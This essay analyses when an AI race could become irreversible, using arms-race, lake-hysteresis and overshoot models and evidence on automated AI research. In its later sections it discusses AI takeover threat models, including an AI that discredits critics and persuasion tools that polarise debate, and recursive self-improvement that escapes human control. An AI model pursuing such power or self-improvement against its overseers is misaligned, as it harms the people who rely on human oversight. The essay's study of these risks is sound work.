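# How to identify in advance the point at which an AI race becomes irreversible

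## What an AI race is and why a point of no return matters

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up AI development because others might get ahead. A company that hurries only because its customers are impatient is competing in the ordinary way, not racing. The worry is that racers will skip precautions, such as a month of testing or a security review, to move faster. *Racing intensity* is how much effort rivals put into speed at the expense of caution. Models of AI races treat it as one quantity, which is a useful simplification. Many people, including a good number who build AI systems, fear that the competition could pass a point after which nobody can slow it.

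The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees no constraint on either except money and physical limits. The leading American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The US government titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collect similar official statements, including one by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of AI whose goals imperfectly match human ones. According to Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 as having put China in the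 lead. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that both governments voice concern about the risks but keep racing.

### How close the rivals are in late 2026

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are proprietary. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore gives a rough comparison of the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days by 3 December. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached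 these scores earlier with models they keep private, so the real gap could be different.

Other measures give a wider gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's method, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The gap probably shouldn't be stated more precisely than three to eight months, and even that range may understate it for some dangerous skills.

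The United States is far ahead of China in AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

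Arbel and Tokson argue that a country with a seventh of its rival's hardware can stay only a few months behind because AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about the method. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

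By Raschka's figure, a leader that paused alone for three months while its rivals kept their pace would lose its whole lead. But if the rivals' progress comes partly from copying the leader, a pause would slow them too, and the leader would lose less of its lead than it fears. Nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from copying, and a company deciding whether to pause will tend to assume that its rivals wouldn't slow down.

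### Feedback, thresholds and tipping points

A crowded restaurant works in a similar way, with each table adding to the noise by talking over the others. Suppose one table starts talking one unit louder, and the rest of the room responds to each unit of extra noise by adding half a unit. The successive responses are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the noise settles two units above where it began. If the room adds nine tenths of a unit each time, the noise still settles, but ten units up. If it adds a full unit or more, each response is at least as large as the one before, and the noise climbs until people can't talk any louder or leave.

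The restaurant example illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Escalation* is a rise in racing intensity in response to a rival's rise, as when one table gets louder because the next one did. *Reinforcing feedback* is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. A *restoring force* pushes the intensity back down. In the restaurant, that would be sore throats or a waiter who asks for quiet; in an AI race, it would be cost, regulation, fear of accidents or an agreement. The *threshold* is the value of a condition at which reinforcing feedback overcomes the restoring forces. Here, it is a response of one unit for each unit of a rival's rise. A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a small further push produces a large, self-sustaining change.

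The example also shows why thresholds are hard to see. The outcome depends on how strongly the tables respond to one another, but a visitor at the door hears only how loud the room is. A room can be loud but stable if the response is one half, or quiet but unstable if it is 1.1, although the instability may take a while to notice. If an AI race works this way, a threshold may be far off despite record spending on data centres, or close during a calm quarter.

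People often confuse the rivalry loop with a second one, *automated AI research*, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human labour, so that better AI builds better AI faster. In a comment published with the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a race towards an "intelligence explosion" and likens that explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His critical point is in the technology, whereas rivalry is a loop between people. Rivalry could run away with no automated research at all, and one cautious developer without rivals could in principle still set off the technical loop. The danger is that each loop feeds the other, since about the strongest reason a company could have to hurry is that a rival is getting close to automated research.

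### Why anyone would want to know beforehand

The *point of no return* is the last moment at which the available measures could still prevent or undo the change. It can come well before anything visible happens, because measures take time. If a treaty would take two years to negotiate and put into effect, but the threshold is eighteen months away, the treaty is already too late to prevent the crossing, even though nothing has visibly changed.

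Early measures can also take little effort, and the same measures may fail if they are tried later. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork laid in advance, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate on AI or have to do it by much worse means. Much of that groundwork, such as methods for checking what a rival is training, slows nobody down until somebody decides to use it.

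A *false alarm*, a warning after which the race does not pass the point of no return, also does harm. Slowing down on a mistaken warning delays useful medicine and science, may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and makes the next warning easier to ignore. It might even add to the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest period is the long, uncertain one before very capable AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable. I am fairly confident that Brundage has the stronger case on secrecy,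 because Kreps's argument depends on a transparent race and competitors have strong reasons to hide what they have. But Kreps is right that slowing down is not automatically the safe choice.

### Is there a race, and can anyone still slow it?

The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* assume that the world cannot yet deliberately slow AI development, but could still become able to. Their main reason is that slowing down requires coordination. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but do not say when to use them.

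Game theorists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), applied the term to the companies that summer. If the term fits, a race can continue even though nobody in it wants it to, and an agreement that each side could verify might end it. The signatories know the companies from inside, which gives some weight to their account of the pressure but much less to the hope that the tools can arrive in time.

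Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed the statement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. He does want to slow down enough to get through what he calls the most treacherous stretch, and he proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

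Amodei also believes that competition can itself create a restoring force. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says this works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead also accelerates the field. Because he runs one of the companies whose speed is in question, his view of what is feasible partly reflects what Anthropic is willing to do.

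In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Gardels reports a distinction drawn by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell separates the moment when humans lose control of AI from an earlier one that is much harder to perceive, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to control it. He says most of the people he talks to believe the earlier moment has already passed.

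The evidence here is thin because it is a report of private opinions about two durations that nobody knows. Passing Russell's earlier moment also doesn't necessarily mean reaching a point of no return. The time left depends on how fast companies go, so if they slowed down enough, the first duration could again exceed the second. Russell seems to allow for this, since he reads the executives' warnings as signals to governments to step in. He says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop if everyone else does. That position is in some tension with Amodei's November essay.

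Other writers object to the word "race", or at least to "arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that countries adopting it widely are not stockpiling a weapon. In October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real contest is over which organisations learn to use it well. The budget figure is a good argument against a military arms race, but it has little bearing on the race between companies, which spend their own money. Scharre also accepted in 2021 that the perception of a race could by itself lead states to cut corners on testing.

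Liu and Widder go further and argue that commentators help create the race they describe. They compared how officials and the public in the US and China talked about DeepSeek, and found that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, US export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. When DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, American officials took this as grounds for tighter controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that controls fail. Arbel and Tokson add that the competition has no finish line, so a lead gives only a temporary advantage. They concede that AI that improves itself might be an exception, but expect hardware and electricity to limit the returns.

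As far as one can tell, these critics are right about the finish line. But an AI race in the sense used here requires neither a finish line nor weapons, only rivals who speed up because of one another, and the reinforcing feedback that Liu and Widder describe makes them do so. The critics differ from the signatories mainly over the remedy. If belief drives much of the loop, changing what officials believe could weaken it without a treaty, and loud warnings that the race is about to become unstoppable could strengthen it.

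Identifying the point in advance takes several steps. The first is to define what would be irreversible and which changes in technology, money or politics could make it so. Climate scientists and ecologists have methods for detecting an approaching threshold in data, but these need to be tested on AI. Someone must then decide how strong a signal justifies acting, a problem also found in finance and intelligence work. Another method is to start with the measures that could slow a race and work backward from how long each would take. Past arms races offer a check on all of these methods. The hardest difficulty is that the threshold may move depending on what rivals decide. Only after addressing this can one determine which points, if any, could be identified beforehand.

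## Defining what would be irreversible

A claim that something is irreversible is incomplete unless it specifies what people cannot undo, who would have to undo it, how, within what time, and what they would have to give up to do so. Warnings about an AI race usually leave most of this out, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the race is reversible.

Lakes that people have tried to restore show how much the missing details matter. When sewage or farm runoff carries too much phosphorus into a lake, algae multiply and the deep water runs short of oxygen, which ecologists call eutrophication. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80% in 1973. According to Jacqui Meyers of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus from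 earlier years. Treating the sewage did not reverse the damage within eight years, but dredging or another twenty years of waiting might have.

Lake Mendota in Wisconsin could take far longer to recover, as the title of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* suggests. But in it, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter says the damage is "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". A sewage engineer and a farmer could therefore correctly give different answers about whether the same lake's damage is reversible.

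In an AI race, how hard a change is to reverse can depend on whether companies act alone or together. Suppose every leading company has cut its safety testing from three months to one. Any of them could go back to three months tomorrow, but if its rivals didn't follow, the two extra months would use up about two thirds of a 93-day lead, the gap that Raschka measured in early December. If they all went back together, none of them would lose ground.

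Whether a race is irreversible also depends on what has to be undone. OpenAI's competitors can't unlearn that reasoning models work, but they could still slow down. A race may therefore be reversible even though the knowledge it produces is permanent. Reversing the race itself means reducing racing intensity. A usable claim might be that after 2028 the American and Chinese governments, acting together and making only sacrifices both would accept, could not limit computing power enough to bring racing intensity back to its 2025 level within two years. That claim may well be false, but it is specific enough to dispute.

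### Runaway growth can be reversible

People often treat a race that has run away as one that nobody can reverse. The oldest mathematical model of an arms race shows that these are different things. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, spent the last 25 years of his life looking for a mathematical theory of the causes of war. His equations, which *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) restates, describe how fast two countries arm. If both countries have the same constants, they are:

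dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The constant k is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a is the fatigue and expense of maintaining its own. The constant g is its standing grievance against the other, which is negative if the prevailing mood is friendly. In the terms used for AI races, k drives escalation and a is a restoring force.

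If a = 0.4, g = 1 and k = 0.3, with time in years, two countries that are both at 10 stay there, because the rival's arms add 3 a year, fatigue takes away 4 and grievance adds 1. From any other starting point, both countries drift towards 10. If k rises to 0.5 when they are at 10, the rival's arms add 5, fatigue still takes away 4 and grievance still adds 1, so each country gains 2 a year, and the gain gets bigger as they arm. In the long run, arms double about every 7 years, without limit.

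Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) gives Richardson's equation for the two countries' combined budgets, which makes the reason easy to see. Apart from a constant, the total grows at a rate of k minus a. If k is smaller than a, the race settles, and if k is larger, it runs away. (When the two countries have different constants, it runs away if the product of their reactions exceeds the product of their fatigues.)

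Anyone who can lower k can completely reverse this runaway. Suppose both countries start at 10 and k stays at 0.5 for ten years, by which time each has reached about 44. If k then returns to 0.3, arms fall slowly back towards 10. The excess over 10 halves about every 7 years, so it takes about 35 years to get within one unit of 10. A government that needed the old level back within a decade would still have reason to call the change irreversible.

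The point of no return also depends on the means of intervention. Suppose that nobody can change k, but a mediator can improve relations enough to lower g from 1 to −5 at most. At k = 0.5, this stops the growth only while arms are below 50, because reaction and fatigue together add a tenth of the current level each year. Starting from 10, the countries pass 50 after about 11 years. After that the mediator can no longer stop the growth, though somebody who can bring k below a still could, however late they acted.

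The model is crude. As the political scientist James Fearon points out, its countries react automatically and make no decisions. They also react immediately. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay* adds a time lag, and even a simple lag can change the result. With k = 0.3, the race settles if there is no delay, but if each country responds to both its rival's arms and its own with a delay of more than about 2.2 years, the lead swings back and forth between them more and more widely. Even so, the main lesson probably holds, which is that fast growth, even exponential growth, is not in itself evidence that a race has become irreversible.

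### A model in which a race stays up

For a change to persist after its cause has gone, something else is needed. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, supplied a standard example. A simplified version of their lake model is:

dx/dt = g − x + r x²/(1 + x²)

In a lake, x is the phosphorus in the water and g is the phosphorus coming in from outside. The term −x is what settles or washes out, and the last term is what the sediment releases. The sediment releases almost nothing while x is small and much more as x rises, but never more than r.

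x can also stand for racing intensity. Then g is outside pressure to hurry, for instance from investors, −x is the restoring forces, and the last term is escalation as rivals respond to one another. Escalation levels off because people can only work so fast, and r sets how strong it gets. The equation is an illustration, since nobody has fitted it to an AI race and its numbers have no units one could look up. But it shows what kinds of irreversibility are possible, which correspond to the three classes of lake that Carpenter and colleagues distinguish.

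If r is below about 1.54, the lake is reversible, meaning it recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut in phosphorus. With r = 1, for example, raising the pressure from 0.15 to 0.16 increases racing intensity from 0.18 to 0.20, and lowering the pressure to 0.15 returns it to 0.18.

At r = 1.8 the lake model shows *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change requires going back further than the point where it began. As outside pressure slowly rises, racing intensity reaches 0.29 at a pressure of 0.15, just below the tipping point of 0.154, then jumps to 1.27 at a pressure of 0.16. Bringing the pressure back to 0.15 lowers the intensity very little, and even at 0.10 it is still 1.0. The race collapses only when the pressure falls below 0.094, and at 0.09 the intensity is down to 0.11. Between 0.094 and 0.154, the same pressure can produce a calm race or an intense one, depending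 on what happened before.

Above r = 2, a lake that has tipped is irreversible in the sense that no cut in incoming phosphorus, even to zero, restores it. With r = 2.2, a race tips at a pressure of 0.121, and if all outside pressure then disappears, racing intensity settles at 1.56 because the rivals keep responding to one another. But Carpenter and colleagues say only that cutting phosphorus *alone* won't work. The race in the model would still end if outside pressure became negative enough, below about −0.105, or if r fell far enough. In an AI race, lowering r would mean making rivals less responsive to one another, perhaps through an agreement whose *verification* (how each party checks that the other complies) both sides trust.

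A race in this model levels off and then stays at that level, so a steady pace of AI development would not be reassuring in itself. In Richardson's case, by contrast, growth had no limit, but anyone who could lower k could undo it.

This kind of irreversibility is hard to identify in advance because a reversible race and an irreversible one can look nearly the same before they tip. At a pressure of 0.10, a race with r = 1.8 has an intensity of 0.13 and one with r = 2.2 has an intensity of 0.15. If the pressure were removed after both had tipped, the first race would end and the second would continue. They differ in how rivals would respond at levels of racing not yet reached.

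Competition need not have this structure. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI for cybersecurity. The defender's investment raises the attacker's return from investing, because there is more defence to wear down, so the two escalate. But under Bono's conditions, they converge on the same levels of investment from any starting point. Although this escalation can be very expensive for both, it has no hysteresis, meaning that a temporary shock leaves no lasting effect. Convergence depends on both sides adjusting smoothly, and Bono excludes cases in which the attacker's AI wears down the defence especially fast, because investment can then settle at several different levels.

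The choice of model therefore largely determines the answer before anyone looks at data. To tell whether an AI race has hysteresis, one would need to know whether escalation gets stronger and then levels off, as in the lake, and how strong it gets. Evidence that rivals respond to one another is plentiful but isn't enough, because they do so in all three models.

### Why the point of no return can come after the threshold

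Crossing a threshold starts a change but doesn't complete it. Suppose that r = 1.8 and the race is calm, with a pressure of 0.10 and an intensity of 0.13. The pressure then jumps to 0.20, well past the tipping point at 0.154, and stays there. Racing intensity begins to climb, but it takes a while, and people can still bring it down by reducing the pressure again. How far they have to reduce it depends on when they act:

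| Time since the pressure jumped | Pressure must come down to |
|---|---|
| up to 3.7 | just under 0.154 |
| 6.6 | just under 0.14 |
| 10.0 | just under 0.10 |
| 11.1 or later | just under 0.094 |

One unit of time is the time in which racing intensity would fall by 63% if outside pressure and escalation both vanished. If that were six months, people who could lower the pressure only to its old level of 0.10 would have five years after the race crossed the threshold to do so before it was too late. People who could lower it only to 0.14 would have a little over three years. Anyone who could get it below 0.094 could reverse the race at any time. So even for the same race and threshold, the point of no return depends on how far people can lower the pressure.

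Scientists call a temporary crossing an overshoot. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large and how long an overshoot can be before the system tips. If R is the greatest amount by which the pressure exceeds the threshold, and t is the time it spends above it, the system escapes when

d × R × t² < 16

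where d is a constant that depends on the system. Since the time enters as a square, it matters more than the size. An overshoot four times as large is safe for half as long, and one that lasts twice as long must be four times smaller.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, tried this on simple climate models. For one model, of the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, they assumed a threshold of 4°C of global warming. In one simulation, warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres per second and stayed weak. In the other, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but returned to 1.5°C within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered despite the larger overshoot.

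Under this rule, the safe length of an overshoot depends on how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. If the pressure exceeds the threshold by as much as it will eventually end up below it, the overshoot is safe for up to four recovery times. If it exceeds the threshold by a quarter of that amount, the overshoot is safe for up to eight. In the paper's models, ice caps and the Atlantic circulation can stay past their thresholds for centuries, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can do so only for years or decades.

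Nobody knows the recovery time of an AI race, or even whether it has a single one. If racing intensity usually took three months to settle after a small shock, such as a surprising release, then by this rule an overshoot as large as the eventual margin of safety would be safe for about a year. If it took two weeks, the limit would be two months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. An AI race may well be one of the fast systems, judging by how quickly DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's o1.

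According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the rule holds when the overshoot is small and long and the pressure rises and falls along a smooth curve, although other shapes change the limit only slightly. The rule also assumes that the threshold stays fixed during the overshoot. In an AI race, the threshold might move if companies used that time to make commitments that were hard to withdraw.

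One system can also push another over its threshold. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, studied a slow system that affects a fast one. As the slow system tips, the fast one may stay below its threshold, cross it briefly and return, or tip as well, depending on how strongly the two are connected. Automated AI research and the rivalry between developers could be connected in a similar way. But each of these feeds the other, and the paper's criterion covers influence in one direction only. The two-way influence probably makes a safe return harder.

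When the 2021 paper on overshoot came out, the researcher Steven Lade told Mongabay (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021) that people might misread it as saying that climate action could wait a century or more. Peter Cox, one of its authors, concluded that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse the change. Cox's reading is more useful for AI. Somebody who believes that a threshold has already passed should ask how long ago it passed and how fast the pressure could come down, because giving up would make the race irreversible.

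### Why it can also come before

The point of no return can come before the threshold if the measure is slow, such as a treaty that takes two years. In the table above, lowering the pressure to 0.10 works if it happens within 10 time units after the jump. If the measure takes 4 units to take effect, people have to decide within 6 units after the jump. If it takes 12, they have to decide at least 2 units before the jump, while the race is still calm.

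Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return for AI in general as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, expects that day to come before an AI system holds political power, possibly by years.

Consider three scenarios in which it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that it has not released. Nobody knows how to give it safe goals, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing AI down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan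 that companies and governments no longer take the risk seriously. An AI race is central only to the first scenario, where it is too late because rivals are close behind. With the same technology and a ten-year lead, the developer would have plenty of time.

Kokotajlo later added that he meant *AI-induced* points of no return. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also end people's influence over AI. Someone deciding whether to start a long degree should consider those risks, but a forecast about AI should leave them out. An AI race needs an even narrower definition, because the last chance to slow a race and the last chance to avoid a disaster may come at different times. A race that nobody could slow might still produce safe systems, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster without any race.

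Visible economic change is a poor guide to either date. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come years before or years after AI speeds up world economic growth. A company may need years to build the factories and products that raise growth, but an AI system that only has to discredit a small group of critics could do so much sooner. He compares this with European colonialism, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth only picked up strongly around 1850. He rightly warns against relying on the comparison, because one can find a historical precedent for almost any order of events. Still, it shows that a large and lasting shift in power can happen before it appears in economic statistics.

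In the discussion below *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one commenter objected that a point of no return is not a fact about the world, and gave the example of a falling ball. The last moment at which the ball can be stopped depends on the net. If the net can hold a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second, that moment comes two seconds after the ball starts to fall. If the net can hold a ball moving twice as fast, it comes after four seconds. So one cannot find the point of no return first and then decide how strong a net to buy. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that his definition already refers to a particular group with a particular amount of influence.

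The commenter also objected that people lose influence gradually, so looking for a date when it is lost would be a mistake. A pessimist might say that they lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count.

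The commenter is right about the net, but gradual loss does not rule out a date. In the table above, the cut that people need to make grows steadily, so a cut of any given size works only until a certain date. It therefore makes sense to look for the last date on which a given measure, taken by given people, would still work, rather than for a single point of no return in an AI race.

A lack of political will is therefore also weak evidence that the point has passed. Political will can return, and the measures it would make possible may still work when it does. Kokotajlo himself has since proposed delaying AI that far exceeds human abilities, in a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* that he discussed with the legal publication Lawfare. He evidently thinks the world can still slow down.

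### What irreversibility does to the value of waiting

If a step might be irreversible and people are still learning about its consequences, waiting has a value of its own. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of an owner deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can always develop the land later, but can't get the wilderness back after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even an owner who doesn't mind risk should therefore require more than a positive expected return before developing.

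Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company hand its research over to AI systems. There is a 70% chance that this goes well, which is worth 100, and a 30% chance that it goes badly, which is worth −200 and which nobody can undo. Going ahead now is worth 70 − 60 = 10 on average, which is better than never doing so. But if a year of research would show which case is true, and waiting would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90, the government could wait and go ahead only in the good case. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average.

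Nearly all of the difference comes from irreversibility. If the government could reverse the decision in the bad case with a total loss of 20, going ahead now would be worth 70 − 6 = 64, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody learns something during the year. Otherwise the government faces the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth 63 − 60 = 3, so on this argument a pause without the research is worse than no pause.

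But delay can close options too. Suppose a rival country may go ahead while the government waits. If the rival succeeds, the government gets only 50, and if the rival fails, everyone loses 200 as before. The government's average result if the rival goes first is therefore −25. This is a simple version of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, and with these figures it justifies going ahead only if the chance of the rival going first is above about 60%.

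Delaying restrictions on AI also closes options. In Kokotajlo's second example, every year of profit adds to the number of people who would oppose a slowdown. So the Arrow-Fisher argument favours whichever step people could more easily take back, whether that is restricting AI or holding off. A legislature can repeal a temporary limit on training, though it can't recover the lost time. If it doesn't impose a limit now, whether it can impose one later will depend on how much has come to rely on unrestricted training.

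## Changes that could lock in an AI race

Six changes over the next few years seem most likely to take away a legislature's ability to limit AI training. AI systems could take over AI research, dangerous work could stop needing data centres that outsiders can see, and many more developers could join the race. Armed forces could come to rely on AI in secret, too much money could come to depend on continued growth, and rivals could begin to sabotage one another.

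To lock in a race, a change has to make rivals respond more strongly to one another or weaken whatever holds them back, and it has to persist even after people want to undo it. There is a fair amount of evidence that some of the six changes strengthen the race, but much less that they would persist.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic hands a growing share of its research to its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

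Such a feedback loop has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, compares the two effects with a simple example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes a paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and each later doubling is shorter still.

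Forethought sums this up in one number, r, the doublings of software efficiency gained per doubling of the total research effort so far. (It has nothing to do with the r in the lake model.) To double efficiency once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The threshold is at r = 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

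| r | Each doubling takes | Doublings completed in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 4 (16 times as efficient) |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6 (64 times) |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 9 (512 times) |

Even at r = 0.8, where progress is slowing down, half a year brings a sixteenfold gain. Forethought estimates that in the recent past, with humans doing the research, the gain over half a year was twofold. The speed of research when AI first takes over therefore matters as well as r, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the initial speed-up as a separate parameter.

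We can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing what human researchers put in with the progress they made. Forethought cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4). After allowing for gains that these figures leave out, Forethought guesses that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. But human researchers had more chips to experiment on every year, so for a fixed number of chips Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that even this range rests on flawed data and models.

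The share of research that AI does is easier to measure, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into types. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in each, which is a weakness of the method because the model was assessing its own contribution. By these grades, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

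The 26% figure also gives limited warning, because AI's share of the work could rise for years with modest effects and then have enormous ones over the last few per cent. If the figure measured working time, AI did its share instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

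METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up using about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that AI's own help was responsible. It also found no bottleneck holding progress back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

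*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this account, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. However, METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so AI's help probably explains some of the speed-up at Anthropic, though it is hard to say how much.

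In November, OpenAI published another kind of measurement, the *pretraining loss* of 13 models on its own code. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, measured before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

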